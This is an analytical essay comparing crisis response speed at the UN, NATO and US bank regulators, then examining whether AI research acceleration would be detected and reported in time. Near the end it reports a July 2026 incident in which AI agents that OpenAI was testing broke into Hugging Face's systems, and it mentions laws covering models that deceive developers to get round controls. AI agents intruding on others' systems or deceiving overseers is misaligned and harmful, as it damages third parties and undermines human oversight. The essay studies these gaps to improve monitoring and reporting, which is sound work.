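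Since April 2022, any veto has also automatically triggered a debate in the Assembly, which its president must convene within ten working days. The rule makes countries explain their vetoes in public, which may make them politically harder to cast, but it imposes no other consequence. Many governments used the debate on the Gaza veto to praise Guterres for invoking Article 99.

### The emergency platform

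In 2021 Guterres proposed an "emergency platform", a convening mechanism for crises that don't fit one UN body, and he set out the details in March 2023. The platform would be a set of procedures, rather than a permanent institution, for use in a "complex global shock", meaning an event that severely disrupts life for a large share of the world's people and spreads across several sectors. His examples included a pandemic, a collapse of digital networks and an unforeseen event.

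The Assembly would give the Secretary-General standing authority to activate the platform when a shock was large enough. He would consult governments and the presidents of the main UN bodies, then bring together states, development banks, companies and scientists, and ask them for specific commitments. The platform would last for a fixed period. Guterres argued that the response to COVID-19 had lacked such a forum and that leaders had improvised one too slowly.

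The proposal combined a broad test, a single decision-maker and a fairly weak consequence, much like WHO's global health emergency. Many governments still disliked it. Some feared it would let the Secretary-General intrude on matters belonging to states or the Security Council, and others thought it would duplicate existing bodies. An early draft of the Pact for the Future, which world leaders adopted in September 2024, would have had Guterres develop procedures for emergency platforms. In the final text, leaders recognised his existing role in convening governments and asked him to "consider approaches" to complex shocks, within existing authorities and in consultation with member states. The Pact gives him no new authority, sets no threshold, and leaves any further step to those consultations.

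The lack of standing authority may matter less than it seems. In March 2022, within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Guterres used his existing powers to set up a crisis group on food, energy and finance. He can evidently bring UN agencies and willing governments together without a platform. Standing authority might have saved some time and made it harder for governments to stay away, but it would not have obliged anyone to commit money or change policy.

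### NATO's consultations

When a NATO member calls for consultations under Article 4 of the treaty, all 32 members consult in the North Atlantic Council. NATO's *The consultation process and Article 4* (2025) lists nine uses of the article since 1949, all in 2003 or later. The results in the table also draw on the Belfer Center's *NATO's Article 5 Explained*.

| Date | Who asked | Cause | Request to meeting | What followed |
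|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2003 | Türkiye | Approaching war in Iraq | Same day | Air defences and surveillance planes, agreed after nine days |
| June 2012 | Türkiye | Syria shot down a Turkish jet | 4 days | Condemnation |
| October 2012 | Türkiye | Syrian shells killed five civilians | Same day | Condemnation; missile defences after a further request in November |
| March 2014 | Poland, with Latvia and Lithuania | Russia's occupation of Crimea | 1 day | More forces in the Black Sea and aid to Ukraine |
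| July 2015 | Türkiye | Terrorist attacks | 2 days | Statement of solidarity |
| February 2020 | Türkiye | Air strikes killed Turkish soldiers in Syria | Same day | Condemnation; more air defences |
| February 2022 | Eight eastern members | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | Same day | More troops in eastern member states |
| September 2025 | Poland | Russian drones in its airspace | Same day | A new air defence operation within two days |
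| September 2025 | Estonia | Russian fighter jets in its airspace | 4 days | A warning to Russia |

The longest wait was four days, and five of the nine meetings took place on the day of the request. NATO attributes its speed to the permanent delegations that every member keeps at its Brussels headquarters. Security Council members also keep representatives in New York at all times. The people who need to meet are therefore already in the same city, though most of them are ambassadors who must ask their governments how to vote.

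NATO's meetings also led to practical action more often than the Security Council's did. After Poland's request in September 2025, NATO launched Eastern Sentry, an operation to strengthen air defence along its eastern border, and several members contributed forces (Impakter's *NATO Members Triggering Article 4* (2025)). After Estonia's request, NATO only issued a statement promising a strong response to further violations (To Vima's *NATO warns Russia of strong response to airspace violations*). Eastern Sentry was already running by then, so there was less left to decide.

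NATO decides by consensus, so every member has a veto. In 2003 France, Germany and Belgium blocked planning for Turkey's defence because they thought it would signal that war with Iraq was inevitable. To avoid a French veto, the allies moved the decision to NATO's Defence Planning Committee, where France had not sat since 1966. Germany and Belgium then dropped their objections, and the committee approved the equipment for Turkey. The allies had convened within a day but took another nine days to reach a decision.

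### Poland's missiles in November 2026

Members also met about airspace violations without making new formal requests. They discussed incidents in Poland and Romania on 12 August 2026 and expressed solidarity with both, according to NATO (2026). On 20 November three Russian cruise missiles fell in south-eastern Poland, about 35 km from European troops on exercise. Prime Minister Donald Tusk called it a probable provocation, and Russia denied responsibility. Poland had planned to invoke Article 4 but settled for an emergency meeting. NATO's leadership had urged members to use the article sparingly because it feared that frequent use would make it meaningless, according to Kommersant's *Rapporteur* (2026), in which the Russian newspaper summarises another outlet's report based on anonymous sources.

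If the sources are right, NATO's officials worry about alarm fatigue among governments, much as some agencies worry about it among the public. But avoiding the article didn't obviously delay the response. *Po rosyjskiej prowokacji. Czy NATO reaguje zbyt łagodnie?* (Świerczyński, 2026) reports that the Council met and approved air support by 23 November, and also describes criticism that the response was too mild. Three days is within the range for formal requests.

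The harder decision was whether to shoot down missiles over Ukraine before they reached Poland. Poland's foreign minister argued that this would be self-defence. ABC News' *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* (2026) reports that Mark Rutte, NATO's Secretary General, said on 1 December that "there is no consensus on this". By then NATO had sent a surveillance plane, and its top commander was considering what else to deploy.

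### Why meetings come faster than decisions

Shared interests seem to affect how quickly the Security Council and NATO act more than the number of vetoes does. NATO has usually acted sooner, although any of its 32 members can block a decision and only five members of the Security Council can. If each member with a veto had a 98% chance of accepting a proposal, independently of the others, all five would accept it about 90% of the time, but all 32 would do so only about 52% of the time, which should make NATO slower. But the members' choices aren't independent. NATO's members mostly fear the same country, whereas the Security Council's permanent members often support opposite sides.

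How much a meeting still has to decide also matters. Hammarskjöld could recruit troops as soon as the Council gave him a mandate. In 2022 NATO activated defence plans on the day of the invasion because its members had already approved them, and its commander can move some equipment without a new vote. Stopping a war in Gaza or shooting down missiles over Ukraine required members to agree to something they had never accepted. This comparison is suggestive at best, because governments tend to approve in advance the measures they find least controversial.

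Meetings rarely delayed a government that was ready to act alone. The longest delays came before anyone requested a meeting or after members had met and disagreed. There is little support in the record for the worry that discussion would get in the way of action, which John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, raised in 1954. He told NATO's Council that in a sudden emergency it was "more important to take action than to discuss the ...".

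In one case, the Security Council tied a trigger to a consequence that a veto could not stop. When it lifted sanctions on Iran in 2015 as part of a nuclear deal, it let any party to the deal report a serious breach. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and a veto of that vote would bring them back. Britain, France and Germany reported a breach on 28 August 2025. Russia and China tried to delay the sanctions but lost the vote, and the sanctions returned a month after the report.

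Drafters of a new convening right, such as one in a proposed convention on the intelligence explosion, could copy this default for a limited first measure. However, members must agree to the default in advance, and the Council did so in 2015, when all five permanent members wanted the deal. Russia and China also refused to recognise the restored sanctions, so the result was less complete than the rules implied.

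## Can decision-makers meet before a crisis outruns them? Bank rescues

The UN Security Council often meets within a day and then fails to agree. American bank regulators have several times met and committed billions of dollars within a weekend. It helped that Congress had already given them powers for such a crisis and that most banks and markets close at weekends.

### Two emergency powers

One of these powers belongs to the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (Fed), which can lend beyond its usual borrowers in "unusual and exigent circumstances". In 2008 it could lend this way to a single company if five board members agreed, the company had good collateral, and it couldn't get enough credit elsewhere. Congress narrowed the power in 2010. The Federal Reserve (2015) explained in a letter that it can no longer lend to save one failing firm. It can lend only through programmes open to many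 borrowers, and the Treasury secretary must approve them.

The law also allows for absences. According to the Federal Reserve's *Emergency Credit* (2024), if fewer than five board members are available, as few as two can approve a loan, provided all available members agree. In March 2008, four members used a rule of this kind to approve a loan for the investment bank Bear Stearns while the fifth was travelling.

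The other power is the systemic risk exception, which lets the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) protect deposits above its $250,000 insurance limit even when that isn't the cheapest way to deal with a failed bank. Using it requires two-thirds votes of the FDIC and Fed boards and the Treasury secretary's approval. Other banks then repay any loss through a special charge.

The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) counts six uses of the exception, five of them in 2008 and 2009. The planned help never went ahead in three cases, and only two of the six caused the FDIC a loss.

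### The Lehman weekend

Lehman Brothers, an investment bank with about $600 billion of assets, looked like the next to fail after Bear Stearns, and officials had six months to prepare. FCIC's *September 2008*, a chapter from the official inquiry into the financial crisis, describes how they hesitated even to collect information. In August 2008, staff wanted to know who would lose money on Lehman's derivatives contracts. Officials at the New York Fed, the Fed's Wall Street branch, were "very reluctant" to request the documents because asking would send a "huge negative signal". Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked for a "playbook" for an investment bank's failure, but Lehman collapsed before staff could finish it.

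By Thursday 11 September Lehman was about to run out of cash. *Too Big to Fail* (Baxter, 2010), by the New York Fed's chief lawyer, gives the New York Fed's account of what followed. The Treasury, the Fed and the stock market regulator called the heads of the biggest financial firms to the New York Fed on Friday evening, after markets closed. Officials deliberately left out Lehman's chief, Richard Fuld, and executives from Bank of America and Barclays, which were negotiating to buy the firm, according to Chris Wright Media's *Anatomy of a disaster* (2020). Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, stayed in Washington to coordinate with other central banks, according to CNNMoney (2008).

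Paulson opened by ruling out public money. Officials then asked the bankers to finance Lehman's worst assets so that somebody would buy the rest, and to plan for a bankruptcy on Monday in case that failed. On Saturday Bank of America dropped out and agreed to buy Merrill Lynch instead. By Baxter's account, the other firms had agreed by Sunday to finance about $30 billion of assets, though the FCIC writes that they failed to agree on a rescue.

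The deal with Barclays collapsed the same day. A buyer had to guarantee Lehman's trades until the purchase was complete, and Barclays couldn't do that without a shareholder vote. British authorities refused to waive the vote. Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday 15 September, and the worst phase of the financial crisis followed. The next day the Fed agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG.

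### Was the law lacking, or the will?

Bernanke later testified that officials could have saved Lehman only by "breaking the law" (quoted in Money and Banking's *Financial Crisis*, 2018). Baxter explains that the Fed had no authority to give Lehman's trades an unlimited, unsecured guarantee, whereas AIG could pledge its sound insurance businesses as collateral.

The economist Laurence Ball disputes this in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2016). He found no evidence in the records that officials had examined whether Lehman's collateral was adequate, or that the law had deterred them. He concludes that Paulson was the main decision-maker, though he had no legal authority over the Fed's lending, and that he faced strong political opposition to bailouts. The FCIC's evidence includes an email of 9 September in which Paulson's chief of staff wrote that he couldn't "stomach us bailing out lehman".

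Baxter and Ball are partly discussing different measures. Baxter mainly defends the refusal to give an unlimited guarantee, while Ball argues for a loan against Lehman's assets, which he says would have prevented its sudden bankruptcy. Two other economists reply in Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy* that Lehman may have been insolvent and that a loan might not have limited the crisis. The bankers who met that weekend also thought Lehman had overvalued its property, which would have made the collateral hard to value in two days.

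The order of events supports Ball on one point. Paulson ruled out public money on Friday, but officials learned of the problem with Barclays's guarantee only on Sunday, so it can't explain the original refusal. He may have been bluffing to make the banks pay, but the government still seems to have been unwilling to pay before it knew whether the law would stop it. Congress gave the Treasury power to issue guarantees less than three weeks after Lehman failed.

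### Silicon Valley Bank, hour by hour

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors, and 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit. It had invested much of this money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. The timeline draws mainly on GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2023), a review by Congress's auditors, and on the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. The cash balance comes from Fortune (2023).

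| Time in March 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 8 | SVB announces a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it has sold and a plan to raise $2.25 billion |
| Thursday 9 | Customers try to withdraw $42 billion, and SVB ends the day with a cash balance of minus $958 million |
| Thursday evening | The Fed warns the FDIC, and the heads of the agencies begin informal talks |
| Friday 10, morning | SVB expects more than $100 billion of further withdrawals that day |
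| Friday, 11.15 a.m. | California's regulator closes SVB, and the FDIC takes control |
| Friday evening | The FDIC learns that Signature Bank in New York may fail too |
| Saturday 11 | Staff at the Fed and the FDIC start work on using the systemic risk exception |
| Sunday 12, 1.30 p.m. | The Fed's board meets and recommends it |
| Sunday, 5.00–5.20 p.m. | The FDIC's board does the same |
| Sunday, 5.56 p.m. | Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen approves it for SVB and Signature |
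| Sunday, 6.15 p.m. | The agencies announce that all depositors are safe, and the Fed announces a new lending programme |
| Monday 13 | Both banks open under FDIC control |

SVB held about $175 billion of deposits at the end of 2022. Customers withdrew 24% of that on Thursday, and Friday's withdrawals would have brought the two-day total to about 81%. Continental Illinois lost 30% of its deposits over ten days in 1984, and Washington Mutual lost 10% over 16 days in 2008, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison*.

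The last signature on the FDIC staff's memo (Tetrick, 2023, *Systemic Risk Exception Recommendation*) was added at 4.51 p.m. on Sunday, nine minutes before the board met. Staff also asked in the memo for authority to protect depositors at a third bank, First Republic, which they thought might close that day. The final decision did not include First Republic, which survived until 1 May, when regulators sold it without using the exception. Officials deciding at this speed can easily misjudge how soon a bank will fail.

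### Years of slow supervision

The fast weekend followed a long period in which supervisors saw the problems and did little. In August 2021 the Fed's examiners found "foundational shortcomings" in how SVB planned for a sudden loss of cash, but they still gave it the top grade for managing cash until June 2022. In August 2022 they began work on an informal enforcement action, and they hadn't finished it when the bank failed seven months later. The FDIC rated Signature satisfactory overall until the day before it failed, then cut it to the lowest grade. GAO concluded that both regulators had lacked urgency. The Fed's own review also found that its supervisors hadn't done enough about the weaknesses they identified (Federal Reserve (2023)). Bloomberg Law's *Fed Seeks Stronger Bank Rules While Detailing Oversight Lapses* (2023) reported that the FDIC blamed staff shortages for its slowness.

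Since 1991, regulators have had a measured trigger called prompt corrective action, which requires them to step in when a bank's capital, its cushion against losses, falls below set levels. But SVB's official capital ratio was 12%, above the 10% average for large banks, because it left out losses on bonds the bank hadn't sold. The losses on bonds it planned to keep exceeded $15 billion, or 89% of its main capital. The economist Andrew Metrick points out in the American Economic Association's *A textbook bank run* (2024) that the bank's losses had wiped out its cushion by late September 2022. The figures were public, but depositors didn't run for nearly six months.

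A bank's capital is a late signal of trouble, like the death rate in a famine. In 2011 GAO advised regulators to consider triggers tied to unsafe practices, such as poor planning for withdrawals. They considered it but never added any. In November 2024 GAO found that the Fed's lack of enforceable rules on risk management may have delayed action against SVB, according to regreport.info's *Weaknesses in process for escalating supervisory concerns need to be addressed* (2024).

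### What made the speed possible

Few people had to agree. The Fed's board had six members in March 2023 and the FDIC's had five, so the decision needed four votes from each board and Yellen's approval. All the board members voted in favour. The agencies also knew their roles beforehand, as fire crews do under incident command, and the law specified what they could do.

Officials' deadline was the opening of markets. Tokyo's stock exchange opens on Monday morning, when it is still Sunday evening in Washington, so the announcement came less than two hours before Japanese investors could sell bank shares. Officials had time to think over the weekend because closing SVB had stopped withdrawals there, and customers of other banks couldn't send large payments until the main payment systems reopened.

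Officials had most of these advantages in 2008 too. They brought the right people together before the weekend began and had the same kind of deadline. But they disagreed about their powers, or didn't want to use them, and their plan depended on Barclays's shareholders and British regulators, who weren't at the meetings. The 2023 guarantee needed no consent from outside the US government. Two cases can't prove that the need for outside consent explains the different outcomes, especially since the officials in 2023 remembered Lehman and were probably more willing to act.

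A weekend was also too short to sell a bank of SVB's size, though officials could issue a guarantee in that time. The FDIC began offering SVB to buyers on Saturday evening, with bids due by Sunday afternoon. It received three bids, of which only one was valid, and none met the least-cost test.

### The disappearing weekend

The pause was already shrinking in 2023. Metrick notes that regulators had historically closed failed banks at the end of the day on a Friday, but Silicon Valley Bank couldn't last until Friday afternoon.

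Instant payments could leave decision-makers even less time. In July 2023 the Fed launched FedNow, which moves money between banks within seconds at any hour. It initially limited each payment to $500,000, so withdrawing $100 billion would have taken at least 200,000 payments. The Fed has raised the limit to $10 million, which cuts the minimum to 10,000 payments. Banks can set lower limits for their customers, and many may do so, but decision-makers could no longer rely on an overnight pause like the one between SVB's two days of withdrawals. In 2024 the Fed also proposed opening Fedwire, its system for large payments, every day of the year.

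Some markets already trade all weekend. Late on Friday 10 March 2023 the company behind USDC, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar, disclosed that it had $3.3 billion at SVB. The token fell below 90 cents on Saturday and recovered after Sunday's announcement. Stock exchanges have mostly planned longer hours on weekdays, which would leave Saturdays free but remove the overnight break in trading. That break matters too, since the Fed announced its loan to AIG on a Tuesday evening.

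Officials disagree about how much technology speeds up a run. In its review, the Fed said social media had helped fuel the run on SVB. The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023) found little sign that technology had held depositors back in 1984 or 2008, and put more weight on how closely connected SVB's customers were. If that is right, instant payments may not make a weekday run much larger but would still let it continue overnight. They could also help rescuers. On the Thursday, SVB sought a $20 billion loan from a bank funding system that "wasn't built for speed", according to Fox Business' *How the last-ditch effort to save Silicon Valley Bank failed*.

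The Congressional Research Service's July 2026 account says officials have broad discretion because systemic risk is "unpredictable and fast moving." Discretion lets officials decide faster, but it doesn't stop withdrawals in the meantime. Governments can instead order a pause. President Franklin Roosevelt closed every American bank for a week in March 1933, and US stock exchanges now halt trading for 15 minutes if the market falls 7%. Unlike a weekend, an ordered pause may cause people who expect it to rush to withdraw first. The pauses that some people propose for AI development would also need an order or an agreement, since that work doesn't stop for weekends.

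### Why easy rescues invite risk

Officials who can use a power within hours may use it too readily. The Congressional Research Service warns of "itchy trigger fingers" and notes that the failure of two mid-sized banks posed little danger in isolation. Other banks might have withstood the withdrawals without help, but nobody can now find out because the guarantee removed depositors' reason to run.

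The larger worry is moral hazard, people's tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear the loss. Large depositors have less reason to choose a careful bank if they expect the government to protect them. Skinner argues in *Financial Stability and Bank Agency Discretion* (2025) that the 2023 guarantee went against Congress's purpose in capping deposit insurance. Fed staff raised the moral hazard problem that weekend but still recommended the guarantee. The FDIC now puts the cost at $16.7 billion, which it is recovering from 110 banks with large uninsured deposits.

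The rescue didn't protect SVB's shareholders or bondholders, so such investors still had a reason to be careful. Congress could also limit officials' discretion, though Yellen and her successor as Fed chair, Jerome Powell, both opposed further limits on emergency lending (Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2020)). The limits Congress set in 2010 didn't stop the Fed from responding aggressively to COVID-19 or creating a new lending programme in March 2023. They would matter more if the Fed again wanted to lend to a single company, as it did with AIG.

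Charging banks in advance for a guarantee of their largest deposits would not slow a rescue. SVB paid no premium for that guarantee, and surviving banks paid for it afterwards. A charge that rose with a bank's uninsured deposits and its losses on bonds it hadn't sold would have made SVB's strategy more expensive well before March 2023.

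## Would an AI acceleration be noticed and reported in time?

Bank examiners had access to Silicon Valley Bank's accounts and still acted late. With AI, outsiders would first have to obtain the figures, and the companies that hold them mostly choose what to publish. Two leading AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, released some measurements in 2026, and METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes its own.

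### What people measure now

The Anthropic figures below come from Chan and colleagues and from Kwa (2026), which gives a METR researcher's own opinion. The OpenAI figure comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), and the task lengths come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself.

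| Indicator | Latest value | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of the code Anthropic approves | Over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025 | Anthropic |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision | 26% in August 2026, up from 1% in March | Anthropic |
| Code that Anthropic's contributors add per day | Eight times the 2021–2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
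| Agent labour in OpenAI's research organisation | 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026 | OpenAI |
| Length of task that a public model completes half the time | Up to 27 hours of skilled human work in November 2026, doubling about every 3.6 months | Anyone with access to the model |

Outsiders can check only the task lengths, and only for released models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development.

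The internal figures are hard to interpret too. An eightfold increase in code does not imply an eightfold increase in research. Kwa argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, but some of his colleagues disagree. OpenAI's figure counts hours of effort regardless of what they achieved. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the researchers also had much more computing power than in 2025. Agents still did very little high-level planning, and people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

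METR's doubling time looks more reliable than its task lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Lengths on real work may be far shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that lengths extrapolated from METR's chart, at an 80% success rate, were 33 times OpenAI's own measurement and 41 times Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the chart would predict. If that continues, it would cast doubt on the doubling time as well.

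### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has already set a threshold for AI acceleration, and its record so far offers limited evidence about whether outsiders would learn of an acceleration in time. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions. First, progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the increase must plausibly come from AI rather than from other causes, such as more computing power.

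In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR staff, who saw the private version, calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97. They suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The wording resembles the hunger assessments that cluster just under a cut-off, though a single case can't show a bias.

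METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results, which METR published on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

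In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If so, the public learned of it 113 days late. That week, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company had already met it.

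Outsiders can't settle this question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors. Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR access and for letting it say what kind of evidence was missing. But the company still writes the test, holds the data and decides what the public may see.

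Staff surveys don't solve this problem. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and found that the report's employee survey was little evidence of the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. Even an accurate survey wouldn't show how much faster staff must work before overall progress doubles. Anthropic once estimated that doubling progress would take roughly a 40-fold gain, about ten times the fourfold gain staff reported at the time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about fivefold, and Cotra guesses about tenfold. Staff now informally report a gain of about 12-fold, which is above the Redwood and Cotra estimates but far below Anthropic's.

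### How late the public data are

Public data eventually show an acceleration. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index and found that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies developed models that reason step by step. But the analysis includes a model from November 2025, so it came at least 19 months after the change. Epoch AI's fuller study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. It appeared two years after the change.

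Part of this lag is unavoidable. A few good scores could be luck or the start of a steeper trend, so analysts have to wait for more models to tell which. Companies also withhold their newest models for a time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace. The acceleration became clear only with the unreleased models included.

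### How fast progress could become

Chan and colleagues estimate a tenfold speed-up within about a year and a half of full automation, which no company has reached. The estimate depends on r, the returns to research effort, which compares the growth of the research workforce with the rising difficulty of finding new advances. Progress slows if r is below 1, keeps its pace if r is exactly 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, based on historical data from three areas of AI research, range from 1.2 to 1.9.

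The calculation treats AI software as having a quality, A, and assumes that the automated workforce grows in proportion to it. With the average of the historical estimates, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^0.39. The steps are then:

1. Each doubling of A makes progress 2^0.39, or about 1.31, times faster.
2. The next doubling therefore takes only 76% as long.
3. At today's pace the first doubling takes about 4.5 months.
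4. A tenfold speed-up needs about 8.5 doublings, which take about 17 months in total.

Under the same equation, the early months would give little warning. After 4.5 months, progress would be only 31% faster than today, well within the uncertainty of METR's estimate for Anthropic. The pace would double after about nine and a half months. Going from five times today's pace to ten would take only about two months.

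All this assumes that r stays at its current value and that nothing else slows the acceleration. The 90% ranges are wide, and two of the three include values below 1, at which no explosion would happen. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some gains counted as software improvements may have come from more chips. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including those would raise r.

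Computing power is the most serious of the possible limits. Researchers have to test new ideas by running experiments on chips, and a larger workforce doesn't give them more chips. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software wouldn't help much, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor. The limit is much weaker if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, but nobody has the data to say whether they can. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding as well.

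### What a delay amounts to

The doubling formula used earlier for epidemic losses also gives the amount of AI progress made during a reporting delay. METR's 3.6 months is about 110 days. The last column assumes that doubling becomes ten times faster.

| Delay | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 11 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.6% longer tasks | 6.5% longer |
| 3 days | 2% longer | 21% longer |
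| 15 days | 10% longer | 2.6-fold |
| 120 days | 2.1-fold | About 2,000-fold |

These figures are arithmetic rather than a forecast. A 2,000-fold increase on 27 hours would be a task of about 27 working years, which nobody could use as a test, and a single large training run can take three months or more. Doubling the task length also doesn't mean doubling the danger. The table is still useful for setting deadlines. At the present pace, a two-week delay matters little, and 113 days, the possible delay in Anthropic's case, is about one doubling. If progress became ten times faster, a two-week deadline would allow about as much progress as a four- or five-month deadline does now.

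### What companies must report

California and the EU already require AI companies to report some incidents, and New York's law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rules | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury after someone steals or alters a model or its developer loses control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
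| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same as in California | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice for the most capable models | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for most other harm |

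None of these definitions mentions a change in the pace of AI research. A company whose research had become ten times faster without an accident would probably have no incident to report. The closest rule to one on acceleration is a separate California requirement that large developers send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. Chan and colleagues argue that existing rules either cover internal research inadequately or don't specify which indicators companies must report. They want standard reports on indicators such as the share of research that AI produces and the pace of improvement.

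The deadlines also start only when the developer learns of the incident. New York's deadline is a fifth as long as California's usual one, but neither limits how long an incident can go unnoticed.

### A stress test of ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, checked whether rules like these would pick up the events they are meant for. They designed a series of eight tests for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, then took ten incidents through it. Five called for a full response and two for an alert, and three dropped out. The tests worked well for a sudden, serious event with a clear cause, such as a state-backed hacking campaign that used AI. They worked less well for harm that builds up. From this and from the legal texts, the researchers identified four reasons why existing rules miss incidents:

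- Most rules wait for confirmed harm. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon, but not what that person does next. In California's law, only the clause on deception works without confirmed harm.
- Officials assess each incident alone. At the peak, people used the chatbot Grok to make about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who hadn't consented. One such image rates as moderate harm, but millions of them do not.
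- Some thresholds are impractical. A developer can't easily measure a breach of fundamental rights. California's figures for a catastrophe, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion of damage, are clear but miss a great deal below them.
- The rules expect an event with a beginning and an end. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, and no date marks the start of that.

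An acceleration of AI research would run into at least the first and last of these problems, since it might do no harm for months and would have no obvious first day. Gomez and colleagues propose a remedy used by banks, which track their fraud losses against a normal level and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. This method suits an acceleration fairly well, because an acceleration is an abnormal change in a rate. But it needs an agreed baseline, and they warn that without one each developer will set its own.

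The team chose the ten incidents and judged the results itself, mostly using its own tests rather than the laws, and none of the incidents was an acceleration. The exercise shows convincingly that the rules have gaps, but it doesn't establish what share of real incidents those gaps would affect.

### Twelve days in July

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates of the break-in and of OpenAI's disclosure are public. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the break-in from the victim's side, and OpenAI's account of its research gives the date of the shutdown.

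| Date | Event | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | The agents' activity begins | 0 |
| 13 July | The activity ends | 4 |
| 13–16 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and responds | 4–7 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public, without knowing whose model was responsible | 7 |
| About 20 July | OpenAI recognises that the agents were its own, and shuts down a service it uses for training | 11 |
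| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 12 |

OpenAI disclosed the incident about a day after recognising it, which would have met every deadline above except perhaps California's 24 hours for imminent danger. A stricter deadline would not have shortened the 11 days before that, because none of the deadlines would have started running for OpenAI yet. OpenAI took longer to detect its own agents' activity than the 7-1-7 target allows for detecting an outbreak. If the length of tasks AI can complete were doubling every 11 days, it would have doubled by the time OpenAI recognised the incident.

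Hugging Face's monitoring had detected the intrusion by 16 July at the latest, and its notice that day described the attacker as an autonomous system of AI agents. OpenAI, which was running such agents and had records of what they did, took about four more days to connect them to the intrusion. Part of the intrusion took place over the weekend of 11 and 12 July, which may also have caused some delay. Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

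The law may not have required anyone to report much of this. California's clause on loss of control applies only if someone dies or is injured, and nobody did or was, so only the clause on deception might apply. The EU's code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but a company could dispute whether it covers an internal test.

The case was easy in one respect, because the agents had a victim outside the company, and the victim noticed and said so. Faster research inside a company does not involve breaking into anyone's systems, so there would be no such victim to report it. Unless someone outside has a right to see the internal figures, the delay is likely to be closer to the 113 days in Anthropic's case than to the 12 days in OpenAI's.

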